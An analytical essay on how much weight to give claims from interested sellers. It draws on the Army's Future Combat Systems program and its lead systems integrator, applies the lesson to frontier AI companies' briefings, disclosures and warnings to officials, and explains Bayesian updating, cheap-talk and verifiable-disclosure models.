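# Discounting interested vendors' claims, from lead systems integrators to frontier AI companies

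## What is a lead systems integrator, and what is discounting a claim?

Interest-based discounting means giving a claim less weight because the speaker gains if others believe it. Shoppers do this with salespeople, but governments find it harder because the firms that sell an advanced technology often employ most of the people who understand it. An official who ignores those firms may have nobody else to ask. The US Army was in this position in the early 2000s, when it hired Boeing and a partner firm to help design and manage Future Combat Systems. Officials are in a similar position today with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They need to know when a seller's interest justifies discounting its claim, and when discounting would lead the government to miss a real capability.

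### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned, according to *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (RAND, 2012), a post-mortem the Army commissioned. The Army meant to equip whole brigades from scratch. *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)* (Feickert, 2006) counted 18 manned and unmanned systems, including troop carriers, a self-propelled cannon, medical vehicles, four classes of drone, ground robots and battlefield sensors, all joined by one communications network. They were to replace the Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. The Army wanted a force that could fight as well as its existing one but was light enough to deploy a brigade in four days. Light vehicles carry thin armor, so the plan relied on the network to let soldiers find the enemy before the enemy found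 them. In April 2009, with costs well above the first estimates, the Secretary of Defense announced plans to cancel the manned vehicles. According to *Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), his reasons were that the designs did not reflect the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and that the contract's fees gave the government little leverage over costs. The program ended that year, and some of its parts went to successor programs.

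### Prime contractors and lead systems integrators

A prime contractor is the company that signs a contract with the government to supply a weapon and hires subcontractors to help deliver it. A lead systems integrator (LSI) is a prime contractor that the government hires to help define, develop and integrate a whole set of systems. It also takes on management work that a government program office would normally do. An LSI's functions may include generating requirements, developing technology, choosing and managing suppliers, building, testing, validating and administering (Grasso 2008, *Defense Acquisition*).

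Congress defined "lead systems integrator" in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, and a company can meet the definition in either of two ways. It may be a prime contractor that is not expected, when it wins the contract, to do a substantial part of the building work itself. Or it may sell the government a service that consists mainly of acquisition work closely tied to functions only officials should perform. FCS was an extreme case but not the only one. Grasso noted that when the Defense Department reviewed 60 contracts in 2006, it found 21 contractors doing acquisition work closely tied to such functions.

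Suppose the Army is buying an armored troop carrier through an ordinary program. The government writes a detailed specification that sets the carrier's weight, armor and other features. The prime contractor builds to that specification with its own suppliers, which the Army has little part in choosing. The Army's test command then conducts or monitors the development tests and runs the operational tests, so the people who judge the carrier are not the people who made it.

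FCS worked differently at each of these steps, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Army set the operational requirements (what the force had to be able to do), then worked out the detailed specifications with the LSI, which led to changes in the requirements. For instance, the carrier and its sister vehicles were supposed to weigh no more than 24 tons so that a C-130 transport aircraft could lift them, but at that weight they could not carry enough armor. After studying the problem with the LSI, the Army raised the limit to as much as 29 tons, which meant they would need a larger aircraft. Boeing and its partner, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), held competitions to choose the companies that would build the vehicles, and the Army could veto the result. The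 LSI and the Army also led the test organization jointly, and the LSI recommended how many prototypes to build and what type. Members of the Army's test community worried about whether they could test independently while working so closely with the LSI, and GAO asked whether the LSI was too involved in testing its own solution.

Using an LSI can give the government more control in some areas. The Army had more say over FCS suppliers than it has in an ordinary program, where the prime contractor brings its own supply chain, but it was less independent of the LSI. The Defense Department disputed that loss of independence, telling GAO that the relationship was typical of major acquisitions. GAO maintained that it was not, and its account of who did what on requirements and testing supports that view.

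Joint teams made the day-to-day decisions. Boeing or SAIC led each team, with a government official as co-lead. RAND found that if the two sides disagreed, the contractor's decision stood until somebody higher up resolved the matter. The Army's program manager had the final say on any dispute that reached that level. The contractors also had influence because they outnumbered the Army's representatives. An LSI official told GAO that the team developing the network had 28 LSI representatives for every Army one. The ratio was about 15 to one on the team for manned vehicles, a subject the Army knew better. Some of those counted on the Army's side were themselves contractors.

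The Army accepted this because it thought it had no choice. It lacked software and network engineers, it had too few people to staff a separate office for each system, and its branches (infantry, armor, artillery, aviation) had a poor record of designing equipment together. A company could hire faster and work across the branches. But an organization that hires a contractor because it lacks expertise will also struggle to check the contractor's claims.

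The contractor also had a stake in the answers. Boeing was developing the software on which every other FCS system depended, and a separate Boeing unit had won the subcontract for the soldiers' displays. From 2006 the contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any further FCS subcontracts. The LSI could earn up to $2.3 billion in fees, more than 80 percent of it by a design review planned for 2011, before anyone had demonstrated the prototypes. The LSI had to give the Army its best efforts, but if the equipment fell short, it would still recover its costs and might earn the full fee.

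None of this shows that Boeing misled anyone, and RAND concluded that the LSI generally delivered what its contract required. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that studied the arrangement for the Pentagon, warned, as Francis reported, that the government cannot expect contractors to serve its interest where that might conflict with their own finances. Congress took the same view. With narrow exceptions, Title 10 bars an LSI from having a direct financial interest in building any of the individual systems it integrates. In 2008, Congress also banned the Pentagon from awarding LSI work on a major system, starting in October 2010, to any company that was not already doing that work when the ban passed.

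### Frontier AI companies and their audiences

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. No government has hired one of them to manage a program on the scale of FCS, and their claims reach officials through less formal channels.

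The most direct of these is a briefing. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was planning to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on models the company had yet to release, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been to Washington in April, around the time the company warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Officials took the warning seriously. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that in June an executive order set up a voluntary system for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, another order led Anthropic to take two new models offline, and a request led OpenAI to restrict its latest model to customers the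 administration approved. By August, the government had completed a framework for the voluntary tests, though some of its benchmarks were to stay confidential, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

Companies also publish documents about their models, and California now requires them to. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, obliges a developer to post a report on its website whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, the report must give such facts as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large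 developers must also report regularly to the state, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A false statement in such a document is easier to trace to the company than a remark in a meeting, but the company still assesses its own model and writes the summary.

Companies' claims also reach officials through public forecasts and sales. Executives predict what AI will do and when in essays, interviews and social media posts, which officials read. The companies also want government business. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while working with the White House on safety measures. The same official may therefore be both a customer and a regulator of these companies.

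### Four kinds of claim

Deciding whether to believe AI companies, or whether anyone should have believed the promoters of FCS, means judging at least four kinds of claim. A speaker can be reliable on one kind and very unreliable on another, but people often argue as though there were only one.

A capability claim is about what an existing system can do. For example, a vendor might claim that its model finds flaws in software. Anyone with access to the model and some flawed software can test that claim now.

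A forecast is a claim about what a system will do, or when. Nearly every claim about FCS in 2003 was a forecast, since neither the vehicles nor the network existed yet. Altman's planned briefing on the next generation of models was also a forecast, at least for listeners who had no access to those models. Forecasts can be mistaken for capability claims even when nobody lies. Before FCS began, the Army ran wargames in which imagined units fought with imagined equipment, to expose problems with the idea. RAND found that, over time, the Army came to treat the games as having validated the idea, although a game that assumes a working network cannot show that anyone can build one.

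Claims about cost are also forecasts until the actual costs are known, but they should be treated separately because the records are much better. Governments know what earlier vehicles and radios cost, and they can ask analysts outside a program for an independent estimate. The equivalent claims about AI are about what the next model will take to build, or how much staff time an agency will save by using one.

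The last kind of claim is about danger. Whether it is true depends on the system, who will have access to it, what they will want, and how well others can defend themselves. FCS offers only a loose parallel, the threat assessment that described the enemies its brigades would face. Army staff wrote that assessment and the Defense Intelligence Agency approved it, whereas AI companies often give the warnings about their own systems.

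One statement can combine several of these. Anthropic warned that Mythos was adept at finding software flaws, which is a capability claim, and that malicious hackers could use this ability to threaten critical networks, which is a danger claim. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, later described Amodei as having "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", which merges the two claims. A listener could accept the capability claim after a test and still doubt the danger claim, for example because defenders would use the same model to repair the flaws.

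### Three responses to an interested speaker

People are often told to take a claim "with a grain of salt," but not how much to discount it. Listeners who discount a claim because of the speaker's interest may be doing any of three things.

A buyer may correct a vendor's claim for a known bias. Suppose a contractor's last ten projects each cost about 40 percent more than it had estimated, and it now offers an eleventh for $100 million. A careful buyer plans for $140 million. The buyer distrusts the estimate but still uses it, and would have planned for $280 million if the contractor had said $200 million. This correction requires a track record, which exists for weapons. GAO observed that the military services' own cost estimates are typically optimistic and that independent estimates have proved more accurate. The biased party in that example is the buyer's own program office, which wants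 its program funded.

The buyer may give the claim no weight and plan for the same sum whatever the contractor says. This is reasonable if the contractor would have named the same price regardless of the facts. Ignoring a claim is different from disbelieving it. Someone who thought a network had a 30 percent chance of working should still think so after hearing an assurance that the seller would have given either way. In practice, people can easily go from thinking a claim proves nothing to thinking it is probably false.

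Or they may treat the claim as evidence of the opposite, so that the 30 percent falls to 20. This is a much stronger response, and it makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. For example, a carmaker that announces, unprompted, that its brakes are perfectly safe may give its customers a reason to worry. But a motive to exaggerate is not enough to justify this response, because most sellers praise good products at least as readily as bad ones.

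In public argument about AI, critics seldom make clear which of these they mean. In early December 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits on frontier AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, Amodei's version included outside audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The plan might have that effect, but the accusation is about motive, and a company can want rules that hurt its competitors and also be right that its models are dangerous. It is also unclear which way a company's interests would bias its warnings. Anthropic's warning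 about Mythos may have advertised the model's power, but it also raised official concern, which preceded restrictions on the company's own products. To correct such a warning for bias, a reader first has to work out whether Anthropic gains or loses when officials believe it.

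## Who saw that Future Combat Systems would miss its targets, and how?

Correcting an estimate for bias requires a track record, and FCS produced a detailed one in six years. In May 2003, the Pentagon approved the start of full development (Milestone B). At the time, the Army expected the program to cost $77.8 billion and to have a first battalion ready to fight in December 2010. The figures below come from RAND and GAO. Costs are in 2003 dollars, so none of the growth is due to inflation.

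| | Plan of May 2003 | Plan of November 2005 | Last figure before cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to develop and buy | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion | $113.2 billion (2007) |
| Systems included | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| First operational capability | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |
| Last of 15 brigades equipped | about 2017 | about 2023 | 2028 |
| Lines of software | 33 million | 34 million | over 114 million (2009) |

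Published cost figures for FCS vary widely, mostly because they treat inflation differently. GAO reported that the estimate, including expected inflation, rose from $91.4 billion to $160.7 billion. Leaving military construction out of the 2005 plan lowers its estimate from $120.2 billion to about $119.5 billion.

The planned date for the first battalion slipped slightly faster than time passed. When development began, the battalion was seven years and seven months away. In December 2007, when the program filed its last cost and schedule report to Congress, the battalion was seven years and eight months away.

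Bad estimating explains only part of the higher cost. In 2004, the Army restored systems it had left out of the 2003 plan, changed the makeup of the brigades, and added four years to the schedule. The program office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the cost growth up to 2005 to the Army's own changes, and about a third of the growth to the restored systems alone. The program office was an interested party, but what happened in 2007 provides a rough check on its explanation. That year the Army dropped most of the restored systems and kept the number of brigades at 15, yet only a sixth of the growth went away. The new plan cost 45 percent more than the original for the same number of systems. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of systems were not identical and the Army had also decided to buy more slowly, which adds cost.

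The software estimate proved wrong later, and by a larger margin. By 2007 it had reached 63 million lines of code, about three times what was needed for the Joint Strike Fighter, the next most software-heavy weapon. According to RAND, government auditors warned that year that the new figure might be too low by as much as 70 percent. Within two years the estimate had grown by another 80 percent.

When a formal order ended the program in June 2009, the Army had spent about $14 billion. By GAO's account, it had used about 60 percent of its development money and time and had reached only the preliminary design stage. Missed targets were only one reason for the cancellation. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates also objected that the plan had no place for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had recently spent $25 billion. Because the Army never finished FCS, nobody knows what it would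 have cost, so the critics' cost estimates can be compared only with other estimates.

The money did buy some working equipment. BAE Systems built five prototypes of the self-propelled cannon, and iRobot's small ground robot went into limited production after the cancellation. By 2009, 36 of the 44 technologies that the program still considered critical had reached the maturity that Pentagon policy had required at the program's start. GAO thought the Army had learned what a combat network needs to do and how to test one. It also praised a task force of soldiers who tried early equipment and suggested design changes. The network was much further from working. By early 2011, a successor program using FCS hardware and software had demonstrated 29 stationary nodes, but a full brigade needed 81. Soldiers who moved could lose contact for tens of minutes.

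### Warnings from experts and auditors

The first prominent warning came from inside the program. In July 2000, Frank Fernandez, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most experimental research, publicly called FCS a high-risk program with an aggressive schedule. He expected both technical and conceptual problems. DARPA was managing the early work jointly with the Army, so Fernandez had, if anything, an interest in sounding confident. The schedule he called aggressive put Milestone B in 2006, and the Army's leaders later moved it up to 2003.

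His warning was right but hard to act on. He expected trouble, but he gave no numbers and did not say that the Army should stop. An official who wanted to defer to experts could also have found some who disagreed with him. Other officials told RAND that senior people at DARPA had assured them the timetable could be met. The Army Science Board, which advises the Army on technology, had concluded in a 2000 study that the technologies were "largely available" for engineering work to start in 2006.

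GAO argued more specifically in July 2002, and again a month before Milestone B, that the Army was proposing to develop many systems and a network in less time than the Pentagon typically needed for one advanced system. This argument relied on a base rate, meaning how similar projects had gone in the past. GAO could make it without judging the radios or armor, and it left the Army to explain why FCS should go faster than simpler programs had. GAO suggested breaking the program into smaller pieces, allowing more time before full development, or demonstrating more of the technology first, but the Army went ahead on schedule.

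A base rate can mislead if the new project really is different, but the Army's own decisions soon undercut any argument that hiring an integrator would spare it the usual delays. In 2004 the Army added four years to the schedule, which brought the time from the start of development to the production decision to about nine and a half years. GAO noted that the Pentagon typically takes roughly that long for a single advanced system, and the Army was still trying to build 18 and a network. In March 2005, GAO said that even if everything went as planned, the Army would know in 2008 what it should have known in 2003, and that things were not going as planned. The Army had scheduled a review of the preliminary design of the whole force for December 2004, but it took place in May 2009.

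Besides the base rate, the auditors looked at whether the technologies were ready. The Pentagon rates maturity on a scale from 1 to 9, and at level 6 a technology has worked in a demonstration under relevant conditions. Its policy called for critical technologies to be mature before full development began. In 2003, the Army's research office found that only seven of the 31 critical technologies had reached level 6. The Pentagon's research directorate concurred "with caution" and asked for plans to reduce the risk from the 24 immature ones.

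Other counts of the same technologies differ, but by every count most of them were not ready. GAO wrote in 2006 that none of 49 technologies had been mature enough at the start, and in 2009 that 40 percent had been nearing maturity. The program kept revising its list, which went from 31 technologies to 55 and then down to 44, and GAO favored a stricter standard than the Pentagon's.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) gave a narrower technical warning. The FCS vehicles had thin armor, so they were supposed to carry "active protection," which detects an incoming round and destroys or deflects it before it hits. The Army's requirements included protection against kinetic-energy rounds, which do damage by speed and mass instead of explosives. In April 2005, IDA analysts concluded that an effective defense was unlikely against such rounds traveling faster than 1,000 meters per second. Without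 such a defense, the vehicles would have to avoid being shot at, which depended on the unfinished network, or carry more armor, which would make them too heavy for the planned aircraft.

### The Pentagon cost group

The best quantitative warning came from the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, a team in the Office of the Secretary of Defense that estimated weapon costs independently of the military services. In April 2003, just before Milestone B, it estimated that developing FCS would cost $24.8 billion in 2003 dollars. The Army estimated $18.1 billion, and the Pentagon approved the program based on that figure. Three years later, the Army's estimate had risen to $26.4 billion, although by then it covered more systems.

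Congress ordered the group to update its work, and in May 2006 its new independent estimate put the cost of developing and buying FCS at $203 billion to $234 billion in inflated dollars, 24 to 43 percent more than the Army's estimate of $163.7 billion. In 2003 dollars, the components that RAND lists add up to at least $151 billion, though they include some ownership costs that the Army's estimate of $120.2 billion leaves out.

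The Army kept its own estimate for the Future Combat Systems (FCS) program. GAO told Congress in March 2007 that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had largely accepted the Army's plans for FCS, even where they conflicted with the office's own policies and independent assessments. A year earlier, the Pentagon had agreed with the intent of GAO's recommendations but declined to limit its commitment to the program.

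An official who could not commission a new study might still have corrected the Army's figure. Adding 24 percent to the Army's $120.2 billion gives $149 billion, and adding 43 percent instead gives $172 billion. These results are approximate because the margin comes from inflated dollars. The correction still uses the Army's claim, so a lower claim would have produced a lower forecast. Ignoring the Army's figure would have meant discarding what the program office knew about how many vehicles it planned to buy and what was in them.

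This example is somewhat circular, because the margin comes from the same estimate that the correction reproduces. A fairer test applies the gap from one year to the Army's next claim. In 2003, the cost group's estimate for development was 37 percent above the Army's. Adding 37 percent to the Army's 2006 figure of $26.4 billion gives about $36 billion. The cost group's 2006 range was $32 billion to $44 billion, and IDA estimated about $38 billion in 2007. An official who knew only the Army's claim and the size of the last disagreement could have come close to both teams' estimates.

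That is one success in one program, and the same margin would have been less accurate for procurement. The cost group's 2006 procurement estimate was only about 18 percent above the Army's, so adding 37 percent would have overshot it by nearly $20 billion. This makes sense because a cost analyst can compare a vehicle's price with those of earlier vehicles but has less evidence for estimating the cost of a component nobody has invented yet. A correction should be based on past estimates of the same kind of cost.

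The Army justified the high purchase price partly by promising that an FCS brigade would be cheap to run. The program office, working with the Army's tank command, estimated that one would cost 11 percent less to operate and support than an existing heavy brigade. The Army's own cost office, which was outside the program, estimated that it would cost 21 percent more. The estimates differed mainly because the offices made different assumptions about consumable supplies and overhauls. If the cost office was right, there would be no savings to offset the purchase price.

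### Why the review teams did not stop it

The Army also had review teams, meant to be independent, rate the critical technologies before Milestone B and several times afterward. Program officials told RAND that these teams too often lacked the expertise to make sound judgments or the standing to influence the program. They also said many members had conflicts of interest because they had worked on FCS or still had ties to it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had found the same lack of independence and expertise in review teams across defense programs.

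Even a reviewer with no ties to FCS would have had trouble rating the technologies, because the teams based their ratings on data supplied by the program office and the lead systems integrator. The program also did not always make clear what a technology had to do to earn a particular rating, so a component could score well without being able to do its job.

For example, the Army wanted its vehicles to run their sensors, radios and defenses for at least eight hours with their engines off, which it called "silent watch." In 2003, the official assessment rated the battery technology at level 5, one level below the standard, and stated that lithium-ion batteries would meet the requirement. The battery pack that fit in the vehicle could power silent watch for two to five minutes. A battery that met the requirement and also gave the vehicle enough power to accelerate would have been at least seven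 times larger and heavier than the design allowed. Some officials told RAND that few people in the program knew this. Others said that the ratings were never meant to account for operational requirements. Dividing the energy in the battery by the power the vehicle needed would have revealed the problem, whatever the rating.

But the review teams sometimes gave unwelcome answers, so conflicted reviewers do not explain everything. In 2005, reviewers lowered their ratings of four technologies, including active protection. In 2009, they held eight technologies at level 5 that the program office had placed at level 6 the year before. And although the 2004 team reported that it had found no "show-stoppers," the Pentagon had approved Milestone B in 2003 despite having an assessment that 24 of the 31 technologies were immature. Reviewers who were more independent might have caught the battery problem,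 but they could hardly have given a clearer reason to wait.

### Motives, technology and base rates

Very little of this criticism depended on the contractors' motives. The exceptions were IDA's warning about the contractors' financial interests and GAO's about the integrator's fees. Both were sound and gave the Army good reason to supervise Boeing closely and to pay for results. But neither could be used to predict whether the first battalion would be ready in 2010 or 2015, or that the batteries would run for minutes instead of hours. The warnings that predicted those failures, or could have, came from people who compared FCS with earlier programs, estimated its costs independently or examined the technology.

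Discounting the contractors' claims would also have left much of the optimism uncorrected, because Army leaders had set the schedule and the Army's program office had produced the official cost estimate. Boeing and SAIC made cost estimates too, but RAND found that these often followed the program office's closely, and where they did, they added little evidence.

Judging vendors' claims only by motive would have missed a difference between FCS and the Stryker, another Army vehicle from the same period. In November 2000, the Army hired a team led by General Dynamics to supply the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle based on an existing Canadian design. The first Stryker brigade had its vehicles in 2002, and a brigade took them to Iraq in late 2003. General Dynamics was later responsible for three of the FCS manned vehicles, none of which got past preliminary design. The company stood to gain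 from optimism about both programs, so an official who discounted its promises for that reason alone would have discounted them equally. Asking whether the vehicle already existed would have correctly led the official to trust the Stryker schedule more than the FCS one.

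## How much should a claim from an interested speaker change our beliefs?

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the 18th-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. To apply it to a seller's claim, a listener needs a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability the listener gave to the claim before hearing it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable it is that the seller would make the claim if it were true than if it were false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

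odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose a vendor tells an agency that its new radio network works. Before considering the claim, the agency judges from similar products that there is a 20 percent chance the network works, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Vendors in this market make this claim 95 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, so the odds rise to about 0.4 and the probability to 28 percent.

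Counting vendors gives the same answer. Of 100 such vendors, 20 have a network that works, and 19 of them say so. The other 80 have a network that does not work, but 48 of them say it does. So 19 of the 67 claims, or 28 percent, are true.

The same agency would learn much more from a neutral tester who wrongly passes only 5 percent of the networks that fail, and nothing from a vendor who would make the claim whether or not the network worked.

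| What the agency hears | How often, if the network works | How often, if it does not | Likelihood ratio | The 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interested vendor's claim | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| A pass from a neutral tester | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% |
| A claim the vendor would make regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Silence from the interested vendor | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 3% |

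A vendor who wants to make a sale is more likely to claim success when the network does not work. That raises the 60 percent toward the 95 and lowers the ratio toward 1, where the claim has no weight. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called such evidence "neutral" and showed that it does not change a listener's beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. The claim would count against the network only if the ratio fell below 1, and interest alone cannot push it there, since vendors want the sale whether or not their network works.

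Something other than the claim has to distinguish vendors with working networks from other vendors. Suppose those with working networks nearly always offer a demonstration and give a bare assurance only 10 percent of the time, while the others give a bare assurance 60 percent of the time. A bare assurance then lowers the agency's estimate that the network works from 20 percent to 4 percent, because the missing demonstration is evidence against it.

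A seller's claims can provide some evidence even when most of them are false. In the first example, 72 percent of the vendors' claims are false, so 28 percent of the products with claims work, compared with 20 percent of all products. An official who knew only the 72 percent figure might wrongly take a claim as a sign that the product does not work.

In the last row of the table, only one of the 33 vendors who say nothing has a working network. When most vendors boast, silence is much stronger evidence than a boast, at least if the agency knows that the vendor had the chance to speak. If half of all vendors keep quiet for unrelated reasons, such as secrecy rules or cautious lawyers, silence lowers the chance of a working network only from 20 percent to 16.

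The method's weak point is the 60 percent figure. If it were 30 percent, the claim would raise the agency's belief to 44 percent, and if it were 80 percent, to 23 percent. An agency seldom knows the true figure, because finding it would mean checking what the makers of failed products had claimed beforehand and counting those who had claimed nothing. The figure also depends on the wording. A vendor risks little by saying that a network "works," but few vendors with a bad network would promise that 81 nodes will stay connected in a test next week. Even with a good estimate, the agency would still have to weigh the stakes to decide whether a 28 percent chance justifies paying for a test.

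### Cheap talk

The calculation so far treats a vendor's exaggeration as fixed, but vendors notice how buyers respond. If an agency starts to discount every claim by 30 percent, vendors can exaggerate more. Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can check at the time.

The best-known model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In the standard example, the sender might be a contractor that knows the quality of its radio, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver, a government agency, wants to spend an amount equal to the quality. The contractor wants it to spend a bit more, by an amount *b* (for bias). Each side's loss is the square of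 the difference between the actual spending and the amount it wanted.

Full honesty cannot last, as Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) show. If the agency believed every report, a contractor with a radio of quality 0.50 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55 and get exactly what it wanted. The agency would foresee this and subtract 0.05, so the contractor would report 0.60, and so on without end.

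Vague messages can be credible even when exact ones are not. If the contractor can say only "low," "middle" or "high," it can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, and the agency might then spend more than even the contractor wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither side would gain by changing alone), the contractor in effect reports only which interval its radio falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

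The widths of the intervals follow from the contractors at the boundaries. On hearing a message, the agency spends the midpoint of the interval. A contractor whose radio lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise contractors just to one side of it would switch. Its preferred spending, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4*b* (Koessler 2008 sets out the algebra in lecture slides). With *N* intervals, the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N*−1)*b*, and the lowest interval must have some width too. The largest possible number of distinct messages is therefore the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N*−1)*b* is less than 1.

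If *b* is 1/20, at most three messages are possible. The extra width of the higher intervals takes up 0.6 of the range with three messages, but would take up 1.2 with four. The remaining 0.4 is split equally among the three intervals, so they are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, from lowest to highest.

| Message | Quality of the radio | What the agency spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
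| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The highest claim is the vaguest. "Low" identifies the radio's quality fairly precisely, but "high" covers more than half of the range, so a contractor with a radio of 0.95 can't show that it is better than one of 0.50. The agency spends 0.73 on both. It discounts the excellent radio because contractors with mediocre ones also say "high", which hurts the excellent radio's maker and leaves the agency underinvesting in the best equipment on offer.

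Still, the agency learns a lot from the three messages. With them, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.13. If it ignored the contractor for being biased and always spent 0.50, its typical error would more than double, to 0.29.

As the bias grows, the contractor can convey less information. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, but a bias of 0.1 allows only two. At 1/4, a second interval would have to be wider than the first by the whole range, which leaves no room for the first, so the contractor's words convey nothing. They can also convey nothing when the bias is small. If the agency ignores everything the contractor says, the contractor has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the agency is then right to ignore them. Both would do better with the three messages, but neither can make that change alone.

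In this model, an agency can sometimes do better by letting a contractor decide than by taking its advice. If the agency let the contractor with a bias of 0.05 choose the spending, the result would be off by 0.05 every time, which is better than 0.13. Koessler, following the economist Wouter Dessein, shows that handing over the decision beats listening to advice whenever the bias is small enough for the advice to convey anything. By this reasoning, the Army had a case for letting Boeing and SAIC lead the teams that designed FCS, if the companies' interests were close to its own.

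However, the agency in the model knows *b* exactly, while the Army had no way to measure it. The model also assumes that the contractor wants somewhat too much spending, but not unlimited spending. A salesperson on commission, by contrast, always wants a bigger order, however bad the product. Koessler shows that cheap talk from such a seller conveys nothing if the buyer responds to each message in a definite way and has no private information.

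Speaking to two audiences at once can restore some credibility. Suppose a mining company wants its investors to believe that a mine is rich and its union to believe that the mine is poor. If the company can speak to each in private, neither should believe what it says. In public, claiming that the mine is rich raises both the share price and the union's wage demand. If those effects are about equal, the company has little reason to exaggerate in either direction.

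### Evidence the buyer can check

Milgrom studied a seller on commission who has checkable evidence about a product. The seller can reveal, withhold or vaguely describe any of this evidence but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can watch a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer decides how many units to buy, and the seller always wants to sell more.

Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the seller discloses everything that matters to the buyer. Suppose products have test scores from 1 to 10, each equally common, and at first no seller publishes a score. Buyers assume a score of 5.5, the average, so sellers with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing theirs. The average among the silent sellers is now 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the seller with 3 publishes, and then the seller with 2. In the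 end, only a seller with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers correctly infer that a silent seller has that score.

The proof does not need these steps. The seller can always choose to disclose everything, so whatever it reports must lead the buyer to an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if some were too high, others would have to be too low. Since none are too low, they must match the full data in every case.

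A skeptical buyer can treat vague statements the same way. In Milgrom's example, a seller says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard. The buyer should infer that it does not exceed the standard by much, because a seller whose product far exceeded it would have given the figure.

What a buyer learns from a seller on commission may range from nothing to everything, depending on whether the buyer can check the seller's evidence. The seller's motive is the same in either case, so knowing it is not enough to decide how much weight the seller's statements deserve.

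Milgrom's result depends on a strong assumption, which the article acknowledges, that the buyer can verify both the data and the seller's statement that it has reported everything it knows. An agency that does not know which tests a vendor ran cannot tell a vendor with bad results from one that has no results. The same problem weakened the inference from silence in the radio example.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the data. The seller then presents its best results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. If a vendor ran 50 trials and put five in its brochure, a careful reader would treat the worst of the five as a ceiling for the other 45. To do this, the reader has to know that the vendor ran 50 trials.

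Real buyers are often less suspicious than the buyers in Milgrom's model. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player held private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information, unless they played repeatedly and got feedback. The informed players predicted the others' reactions fairly accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. An agency that buys a given type of system once in 20 years gets very little such feedback.

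### What rival sellers reveal about each other

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition among speakers who provide verifiable information can make up for a buyer's lack of skepticism. People often hope it will, since a rival has good reason to reveal what a seller hides. The paper finds that a decision maker may not need competition if it thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and understands what each speaker wants. Such a decision maker can ask for the missing facts and assume the worst if they do not arrive, as Milgrom's buyer does.

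If the decision maker lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica state Milgrom and Roberts's condition in a more usable form: whatever the truth is, at least one speaker must want the decision maker to know it.

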